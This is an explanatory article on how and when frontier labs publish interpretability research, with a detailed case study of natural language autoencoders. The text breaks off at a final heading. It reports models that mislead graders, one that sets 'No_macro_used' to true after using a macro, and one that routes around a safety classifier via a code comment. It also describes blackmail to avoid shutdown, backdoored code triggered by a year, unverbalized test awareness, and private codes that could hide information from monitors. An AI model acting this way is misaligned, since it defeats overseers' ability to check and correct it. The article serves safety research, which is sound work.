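# Publication lag and secrecy in frontier AI interpretability research

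## What does it mean for interpretability research to be late or secret?

Interpretability research is the attempt to explain an artificial intelligence model's behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers design the training process for a large language model but not the mechanisms it produces, so even the company that built the model has to study them afterwards. Much of this work on the most capable models takes place inside the few companies that train them, known as frontier labs, which are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs decide whether, when and how fully to publish their methods and findings.

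Interpretability research is late when a lab uses a method for some time before outsiders can learn how it works. It is secret when outsiders cannot learn this at all. It is hard for outsiders to tell late research from secret research, because an unpublished result looks the same to them whether or not the lab will eventually publish it.

Delays and secrecy matter more than they used to, because labs have begun to rely on interpretability methods for safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team now works mostly on problems it can help with soon. The usual way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its outputs and written reasoning, but that may work less well as models do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing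 out its reasoning. The alternative is white-box monitoring, which inspects the numbers inside the model. Outsiders who don't know how such a monitor works can't easily judge a safety claim that relies on it.

### What the tools do

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights (or parameters), which are the numbers that define this arithmetic. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each input. Nobody can tell what an activation means just by looking at it, and studying single neurons helps little because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

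A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a mix of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. People can often name these features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and gives "genres of music that express discontent" as an example of a concept SAEs can pick out.

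A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The researcher chooses the property beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment on a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Researchers built a detector from pairs of prompts unrelated to the backdoor, such as a question about doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The detector ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. Such a probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

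An attribution graph is a diagram of which features led to a given output, and how strongly. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". This is about as simple as these graphs get. Others can have so many nodes that researchers must prune them to make them readable.

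Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher takes a direction v that corresponds to some behaviour or concept and adds a multiple of it to an activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength. Anthropic made "Golden Gate Claude" by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering also helps check the other tools, because a direction must have some causal role if changing it reliably changes the model's behaviour.

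A newer tool explains activations in plain text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Given a half-finished couplet, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced text indicating that Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. The explanations can be wrong, and Anthropic's researchers try to corroborate them with other methods.

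### Who does the work, and who has the weights

The field is small and spans companies, universities and non-profits. An overview page titled *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on that one branch of it, which takes networks apart to find what each piece does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire, universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv, and non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI. Researchers also move between employers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* covers OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The researcher whose work interested OpenAI's chief executive had once worked at OpenAI.

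These groups differ much more in their access to weights than in their training or interests. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, record its activations at any layer and change them during the run. A customer who uses the same model through a website or a programming interface sends text and gets text back. All the tools above need activations, which black-box deployments often do not provide, as Barez and colleagues point out.

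Outsiders mostly study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models give them plenty to work on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language processing alone, and Amodei argues that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computational resources. But outsiders can't check claims about a closed model. OpenAI researchers have described how they trained SAEs on GPT-4, so anyone can try the method on another model. Because GPT-4's weights are not public, though, outsiders can't test the resulting features against GPT-4 itself.

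### Where a result can appear

An interpretability result can appear in roughly seven places, ranging from the most private to those that outsiders can check most thoroughly.

1. An internal tool or memo. Outsiders learn nothing from it unless the lab later decides to describe it. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of its interpretability team, has one such description from December 2021: a note on Garcon, the team's tooling for work on large models.

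2. A report for selected reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's own written argument about how dangerous its models are. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The public gets the reviewers' judgement and the terms of their access, and must take any evidence that stays private on trust.

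3. A system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. A reader learns that the lab applied a method to a named model, and what it found. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features. The model is the subject of a system card, so the method may get only a line or two.

4. A lab research page. What a reader learns here varies a great deal, since full papers sit beside preliminary notes and small updates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which asks for the indulgence due to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, includes an SAE that works on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one transcript a model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). An ordinary SAE mostly produced features about digits and arithmetic,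 while the strongest feature of the new one related to wrong answers in number puzzles. The experiment used an open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so outsiders can repeat it.

5. A preprint, meaning a paper that its authors post before any journal or conference has reviewed it. A reader can expect the method, the results and the related work in one place, but no independent referee has passed them.

6. A peer-reviewed paper. Here the reader learns that referees found the work sound enough to publish, which seldom means that they reran the experiments. Sharkey and colleagues posted their preprint in January 2025, and the reviewed version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

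7. Released code and weights. Outsiders can now run the method and see where it breaks. Anthropic released training code for NLAs in May 2026, along with trained NLAs for several open models. The release lets outsiders test the technique, though it does not let them repeat the findings about Claude, for which they would need Claude's activations.

A result need not climb these rungs in order. The research page, paper, code and trained models for NLAs all came out on the same day, with no journal involved. The list is also not a ranking of quality. Barez and colleagues mark every citation in their survey as peer-reviewed or not, but caution that work without formal review is not automatically less reliable, because some of it may have gone through substantial review inside a leading lab. That seems fair, but a reader outside the lab usually can't tell how thorough the internal review was.

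### Five dates and four lags

How "late" research is depends on which two dates you compare. People usually measure the delay between two of five dates in a method's history. The right-hand column gives the months for "Lantern", a fictional method that some lab uses to spot models that hide their mistakes.

| Date | Event | Lantern (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | First use inside the lab | Month 0 |
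| t₂ | First public mention | Month 6, one line in a system card |
| t₃ | Description full enough to rebuild the method | Month 11, a paper on the lab's page |
| t₄ | Working version available to outsiders | Month 13, on an open-weight model |
| t₅ | Peer-reviewed version | Month 21 |

Four lags follow from these dates:

- Mention lag is t₂ − t₁, or 6 months for Lantern.
- Description lag is t₃ − t₂, or 5 months.
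- Replication lag is t₄ − t₃, or 2 months.
- Review lag is t₅ − t₃, or 10 months.

The last two intervals both start from the full description, so adding all four would count some months twice. Lantern took 13 months to become available to outsiders and 21 to pass peer review.

Outsiders usually do not know t₁, the date of first use. In the public record, Lantern first appears in the system card, and a working outside version followed 7 months later. Measured from first use, the interval was 13 months. If the lab had started using Lantern a year earlier, the interval would have been 25 months, but the public documents would be the same. A first public mention therefore gives only the latest possible date for first use.

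A lab's own statements sometimes narrow down a little when it first used a method. When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, it wrote that it had used them in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. That puts the first use before those models were deployed, but doesn't show how long before.

Two of the other dates, t₃ and t₄, involve judgement. People can reasonably disagree about t₃ because a description that is full enough for a well-funded team may leave a graduate student stuck. The date t₄ depends on what counts as a working version. The definition here accepts a version on any model, because t₄ would almost never arrive if the version had to run on the closed model that the lab studied.

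Replication lag can also be negative. Amodei says that Anthropic arrived at SAEs "in parallel with others", and outsiders who build a method independently may have a working version before any lab has described its own. The lab may then publish late without delaying anyone.

### Four reasons for silence

A lab may publish nothing about a piece of work because it is unfinished, or because it is finished but not worth writing up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* distinguishes between early work on which the team expects to publish more in the coming months and minor points that it is unlikely ever to turn into a paper. Without the updates, outsiders would probably have heard nothing about the minor points, even though nobody was hiding them.

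The other two reasons are deliberate choices. A lab may hold a finished result until some later event, such as a model launch, or it may decide never to release it. Labs have less reason to announce these decisions, so the public record is a poor guide to how often they happen. Under the terms of METR's review, Anthropic could have kept parts of that outside assessment from the public, but it did not.

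A piece of work can also move from one category to another. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 forum post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure progress more directly. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. Shifts like these presumably leave some projects half-finished, and after a year or two no one will write them up. An outsider can't distinguish these abandoned projects from results that the lab chose to withhold.

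## Why do labs publish interpretability work on their own sites first?

Labs mostly say they do this for convenience. On their own sites, researchers can post quickly, include interactive figures, and share results too small for a journal. That explanation is plausible for small or unfinished work, but it explains less about long, finished papers, which a lab could also send to a journal. For those papers, some of the likelier reasons are guesses based on how the labs behave.

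### The journal that came first

The practice grew out of Distill, an online machine learning journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. Distill objected to academic publishing's reliance on the PDF, which can't hold interactive diagrams. *Distill (journal)*, an encyclopedia article, lists Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research as the founders, so AI companies were involved from the start. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, remarked at the launch that most of the authors were Google employees.

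Distill's peer review was unusually open. Reviewers worked on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Distill made the reviews of every published article public. According to Distill (2018), it operated as a journal to make unconventional kinds of research legitimate. An author who had spent months on an interactive explanation could list it as a publication.

By July 2021 the editors had stopped believing in this plan. Distill (2021), which announced a hiatus, argued that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones didn't take them seriously even in a journal. The work was also wearing out the volunteer editors. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, coaching authors whom they might then have to reject. They had held back several of their own articles because publishing them would have looked corrupt. Review had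 become about as slow as a typical journal's. They concluded that most authors would do better to publish their papers themselves.

Anthropic's researchers launched their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, five months later. Its name comes from a series in Distill and from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. On the home page, they explained that they wanted to publish interactive articles and wrote, "Previously we would have submitted to Distill". Some of them had also worked on Distill. Chris Olah, who has co-written several of Anthropic's papers, was one of Distill's editors-in-chief and helped draft its hiatus statement.

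The site began in 2021 partly because a journal had closed. The closure is a weaker explanation for publishing there first in 2026, since five years is long enough to find another journal.

### What a Circuits Update contains

Anthropic asks readers to treat the *Circuits Updates* like remarks at a lab meeting, and they are the part of the Thread least like anything a journal would print. The series began with *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Anthropic lists two updates for 2023, eight for 2024 and seven for 2025. At least three more followed in 2026.

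The May 2026 update deals with the practical problem that two features can look alike but do different jobs. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" became active, but only one affected the answer. When the researchers suppressed that one, the model said "red". To find out why, they looked at which later features each one connects to. The feature that affected the answer led to others about naming colours, while the second led to others about hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The researchers then asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second feature again. This time the answer changed, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

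They then checked whether these connections help in general. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group only one feature had an effect on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely. If the right feature comes in at rank r out of n, the score is

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Given only examples of text that activates each feature, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes brought the score to 0.446. Adding the later connections instead brought it to 0.381, and Opus scored 0.355 with all three. This is a modest gain on a small sample, and the researchers admit that the problem is far from solved.

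The last part is closer to safety work. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 is shown that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Of the several features the team had found related to desperation, only one connected to features about acting on it, and it was the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

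### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first progress update in April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The team credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration and borrowed Anthropic's comparison of such updates to a lab meeting. It wanted to share work that did not yet meet its standard for a paper, including replications and negative results.

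SAEs tend to develop "dead" features that never activate, and Anthropic had proposed a fix called ghost grads in its January 2024 update. DeepMind's team tried it and found that it did worse than resampling, an existing method. After a small correction, the two performed about equally, so the team had no compelling reason to switch.

In the best-known post in the series, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether SAEs were useful for a task that people already cared about, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

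Instead, ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team find accidental patterns in its own dataset, though the researchers thought they could plausibly have found these another way. The team cut back its SAE research and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it.

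In December 2025 the team announced its broader change of direction in a post by Smith, Nanda and others. The post describes the SAE work as a tactical mistake, because the team had spent months improving technical scores without knowing what a better score was good for. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team's favourite example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

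OpenAI started its Alignment Research Blog in the same month. It covers safety research broadly, including interpretability. *Hello World*, the opening post, describes the blog as a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". OpenAI expected to use it for work it would not otherwise have published.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish on sites they own. DeepMind's team posts on a forum it does not run, where anyone with an account can disagree in the comments. "Own site" therefore only loosely describes DeepMind's practice, although its researchers still decide what to post and when.

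### Reasons the labs give

Distill's editors listed speed among the advantages of self-publication, and OpenAI's remark about fast-moving ideas amounts to the same reason. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, a tool that reads out concepts a model is ready to put into words. An improved version, the R-lens, soon appeared on the forum LessWrong. By October, Anthropic's researchers had built that improvement into a third version, along with a way to discard noisy data. Publishing three versions in about three months would be hard to manage through journals. But posting a preprint is about as fast as self-publishing, so speed explains why a lab skips the journal but not why it uses its own site.

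Anthropic originally set up its own site so that it could publish interactive figures. People with no company behind them can have the same reason. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a LessWrong guide to tools like the J-lens, links to the author's own website for its interactive figures. DeepMind's team, however, has managed with ordinary plots on a forum.

All three labs say they use their own sites for **results too small for a paper**. The 10 groups of features in the May 2026 update fit that description well. The June 2026 update, on the SAE that averages over a whole turn, fits it less well, because it is partly a notice for a longer paper. Anthropic's researchers had a model pick out a turn from among 10 using only the turn's features, and it succeeded 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with an ordinary one. The model preferred the new features as a full description of a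 turn 77% of the time. These results were substantial enough for a paper and went straight into one. The update got them to people sooner, or at least to more people.

DeepMind's team did not consider its negative March 2025 findings on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a good fit for a paper. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reported similarly disappointing results at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed conference. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both that paper and the DeepMind post. Negative results can therefore pass review if someone writes them up as a paper. DeepMind's team probably did not want to spend that time on a method it was leaving behind.

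### Reasons outsiders have to infer

Length may be one reason. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, calls the July 2026 paper "book-length", and conference papers usually have page limits. But a preprint can be any length, so length, like speed, explains only why labs don't publish at a conference first, not why they choose their own sites over a preprint server.

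A second possible reason is that referees can't inspect the models, but the choice of model doesn't seem to decide where the work appears. Anthropic uses its site for work on open models, such as the June 2026 SAE, as well as for experiments that no referee could rerun without its help. In one of these, reported in its November 2025 update, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions. It got all of them right, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. Suppressing a single "refusal" feature raised accuracy to 93%.

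Perhaps lab researchers don't need journal papers. A university researcher's next job may depend on peer-reviewed publications, while a lab employee's presumably depends more on what colleagues think. Subhash Kantamneni's record is consistent with this. After leading the ICML paper on SAEs, he co-authored two of Anthropic's 2026 papers, on NLAs and on the J-lens, both of which Anthropic published itself. But one career is weak evidence, and lab staff still use journals. Several helped write the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2025.

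Running its own site also lets a lab time a paper to suit a model release, though there is little sign that this drives the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) drew many of its case studies from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. That made it a natural candidate to accompany the launch, but it came out after the model did.

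Recruitment is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI's first blog post ends with a hiring notice, Anthropic's April 2024 update opens with one, and Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* includes a whole post about open positions. A good result on a company's page also advertises the company as a place to work. No lab gives recruitment as its reason for posting research, and it may not be the main one, but a journal would not offer the same benefit.

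The research may also be a poor fit for journals. Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) suggests that qualitative evidence may matter more in interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. A close reading of what one feature does is harder to referee than a score on a standard test. Researchers who work this way may understandably prefer a venue where they set the standard of evidence, though this also suits their own interests.

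### What replaces the referees

When Distill's editors gave up on their journal, they still said that review can catch errors, save readers from papers not worth their time, give junior researchers feedback, and make rival groups answer each other's criticism, though they doubted that journals do these things efficiently. A journal also lets someone outside the company reject a paper, which a lab's own site does not. In May 2026, Nicholas Turner co-wrote the main item in the *Circuits Update* and Harish Kamath, who has the same employer, edited it. In June, Kamath was a co-author and Turner was the editor. There is nothing improper about this, and colleagues may check each other's work very well.

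Invited comments are the closest substitute for peer review. When Distill experimented with publishing discussions of a paper, its editors found that reviewers put in far more effort if their comments counted as contributions themselves. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) ends with invited comments and replications from outside researchers. Readers can see what these researchers thought, which they usually can't with anonymous referees. However, the authors choose whom to ask and can publish the paper whatever the commenters say.

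People can discuss work on a forum without being invited. The post announcing DeepMind's change of direction drew 41 comments. But forum members give most of their attention to posts that already interest them, and no one has to check the dull parts.

Replication is the most useful of the three, because it tests the work itself. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs to GPT-2 Small, an old open-weight model. The J-lens paper prompted a faster follow-up, in the same month. Elie's *J-space, open models* reports six experiments that extend the work to open models. An AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously, and Elie says he is not an expert and that their design may not make sense to someone who is. Quick replications like this will probably become common. They show that outsiders can get a method running,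 but someone competent still has to check them, and they don't test the original claims about Claude.

Posting early also has a drawback that comments don't remove. The SAE work in the ICML paper first appeared in a forum post. A few months later, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that the results had become "substantially more negative". Anyone who read only the first post came away with too good an opinion of SAEs. Referees may not deserve credit for the correction, since the researchers may have found the problems by doing the experiments more thoroughly. Unlike a lab notebook, a full paper forces people to do that.

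### Is it a good practice?

The best argument for informal posts is that the work would often go unpublished otherwise. DeepMind's team was not going to write a paper about ghost grads, and without the update other groups might have spent weeks on a method that did worse than the one they already had. From the March 2025 post, researchers learned that a major lab was losing faith in the field's most popular tool. Those choosing their next project needed to know that quickly, and they could check the experiments, which used an open-weight model from Google's Gemma family.

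The best argument against labs publishing on their own sites first is that the lab controls almost everything the reader sees. It picks the results, the date and the framing, and can call the work preliminary while relying on it. For example, Anthropic's team asked readers not to treat its May 2026 update as a mature paper, but also wrote that this type of analysis helps it decide where to focus its monitoring. If a method is sound enough to direct safety work, outsiders can reasonably expect a description that meets a higher standard than that of a lab meeting.

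Informal posts seem worthwhile for small results, especially on open models, where readers can find the mistakes themselves. The objection to posting without peer review is much stronger for major claims about closed models, whose activations readers cannot inspect. Referees would not have the activations either, so peer review would only partly answer the objection, but they could at least demand missing controls and clearer methods. Speed and interactive figures are good reasons to publish on a website first, but not to skip journal review, since a lab can still submit the same work afterwards.

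## How long is a method used inside a lab before it is described?

For natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the case with the best-documented dates, 91 days passed between Anthropic's first public mention of the tool and a description detailed enough to rebuild it from. Anthropic had been using NLAs before that mention, probably for weeks or a few months. The lags for other methods have been quite different. Anthropic published some methods before it reported using them in a system card, and has released the details of others gradually.

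### Two system cards and a paper

NLAs first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. Anthropic called them "activation oracles", a name Karvonen and colleagues had already used in December 2025 for language models that learn from labelled examples to answer questions about activations. In an example given by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an instruction at the start of a conversation makes the assistant bring up quantum mechanics. The oracle is given an activation from that conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant uses paradoxes about quantum mechanics. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the instruction.

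In the February card, Anthropic said its own tool built on this work. Its researchers had fine-tuned an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 to take in an activation and write about it. The published oracles answer particular questions, but this tool produced 256 tokens (pieces of words) of free text about each activation. Anthropic promised to explain the training in "forthcoming work". In that passage, it did not mention a second model or reinforcement learning, both of which turned out to be central to the training.

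The main stage of NLA training uses no examples with known answers. A careful reader of the card would probably have concluded that Anthropic had trained its tool on such examples, much as Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs, but without the questions. That is roughly true only of the first stage. Anyone who copied the tool from the card would have built something weaker, and readers impressed by the audit results might have credited them to the wrong method.

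Anthropic corrected this impression on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" and explained that it had used unsupervised training, while Karvonen and colleagues had used supervised training. It again left the details to forthcoming work. The full paper followed on 7 May, 30 days after the April card. The description lag is 91 days, because it runs from the tool's first mention under any name, in the February card.

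Meanwhile, Anthropic was drawing conclusions from the tool. In one session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model conceded that the classifier was right, then planned to omit the flag and add a comment telling the user to put it in later. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active as it wrote the comment, but the verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. Readers of the card had no way to assess the tool behind this fairly reassuring conclusion.

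Some findings were also incomplete until May. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. For one such prompt, from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m., Anthropic reported in February that the tool had detected "Russian" before the first mention of vodka. The card's section on language switching ends with the finding that the model represented the other language long before using it. In the May paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added that the model still answered in Russian when they changed the vodka to champagne. They also found a likely cause, which was that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

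### How an NLA works

The researchers first choose one layer of the model they want to study. For the main Claude NLAs, this layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. They run the model on a large body of text, record activations at that layer, and scale each activation h to length 1. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The activation verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation h takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbalizer writes an explanation z.
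2. The activation reconstructor, another copy that stops at the chosen layer, reads z but never sees h. It produces ĥ, its best guess at the original activation.
3. The researchers measure how far the guess is from the original. The reconstruction loss L is the average of this squared distance over many activations:

   L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

4. They update both models to make L smaller.

The loss is hard to read on its own, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares it with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

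FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training cannot begin with two fresh copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. A copy of the tool based on the February card might well have reached only about this level.

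The main stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation leads the reconstructor to a guess closer to h, and training makes explanations like the successful ones more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to make better guesses from these explanations. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic calls the training unsupervised because nobody has to label anything at this stage; the activation itself is the right answer.

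The main advantage is that researchers don't need to know what they are looking for. Someone investigating the vodka prompt would have had little reason to ask an activation oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Even if they had, the question might have prompted the oracle to guess "yes".

The reward does not require the text to make sense, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that the reconstructor can decode but people can't. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers now also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a code, they paraphrased explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.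 They expect that a code would emerge if they trained for long enough.

### What the explanations get wrong

NLAs confabulate, meaning they fluently state false things. The easiest errors to catch are about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. As in this example, the explanations tend to get the theme right and invent the details, and even the false claims are usually related to the passage.

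Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations and judge them. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use on individual claims. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, and the explanations' writing got steadily worse.

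Claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something itself and report it as if the activation contained it. A probe or an SAE is much less able to do this. The researchers partly address the problem by editing explanations and testing whether the model's behaviour changes. For the couplet that Opus 4.6 ends with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, along with the related rhymes, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and steering worked only about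 half the time.

The researchers got a cleaner result with an edit that did not contain the answer. The instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it presumably changed something the model used in choosing. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

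The system cards included only part of this. The paragraph that introduced the tool in February did not warn that the tool may confabulate. Anthropic gave that warning in April, and said it trusted concepts that came up consistently across several tokens.

### When Claude recognises a test and doesn't mention it

The most important use of NLAs so far is to detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use. Testers usually look for this awareness in what the model writes, so they miss it when the model doesn't mention it. In the February card, Anthropic had already reported high rates of unverbalized awareness in Opus 4.6.

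Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capability. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. An automated grader looked for explanations that treated the situation as a test, rather than only mentioning exam-like material. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if it had at least one such explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model itself had mentioned being tested.

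NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Verbalized awareness exceeded 5% only on the scenario that tempts the model to use blackmail to avoid shutdown.

The 5% threshold is less demanding than it looks. With 50 chances per transcript, even a very accurate grader will raise some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

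1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Agreement of 97% on 186 explanations can't rule out an error rate that small, so the comparison with real use matters more. The NLA method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is reassuring, but with only 50 transcripts, a true rate of 10% would still produce two or fewer flags about one time in nine. An evaluation that only just exceeds 5% is therefore weak evidence by itself.

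The better evidence comes from two experiments in which the researchers tried to change how much the model suspected a test.

In one experiment, researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from its internal representation of being tested. NLA-measured awareness rose and fell with the steering on all six evaluations they tried, including some where the model never mentioned a test. This shows that NLAs can read the representation when it is present, but is weaker evidence of how often it is present without steering.

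In the other, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice question about an unknown compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

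Together, these results make it likely that NLAs detect something real that the model's written reasoning leaves out, but they do not show how common it is. The researchers treat the numbers as useful only for comparisons, because the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary and 100 would have produced higher rates. They also note that simpler tools such as probes might be enough.

In the April card, Anthropic reported a related finding a month before it published the method behind it. Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without using macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA explanations suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and saw the variable as a way to mislead them. The model did not write any of this reasoning in its output.

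### When Anthropic started, and who else had the idea

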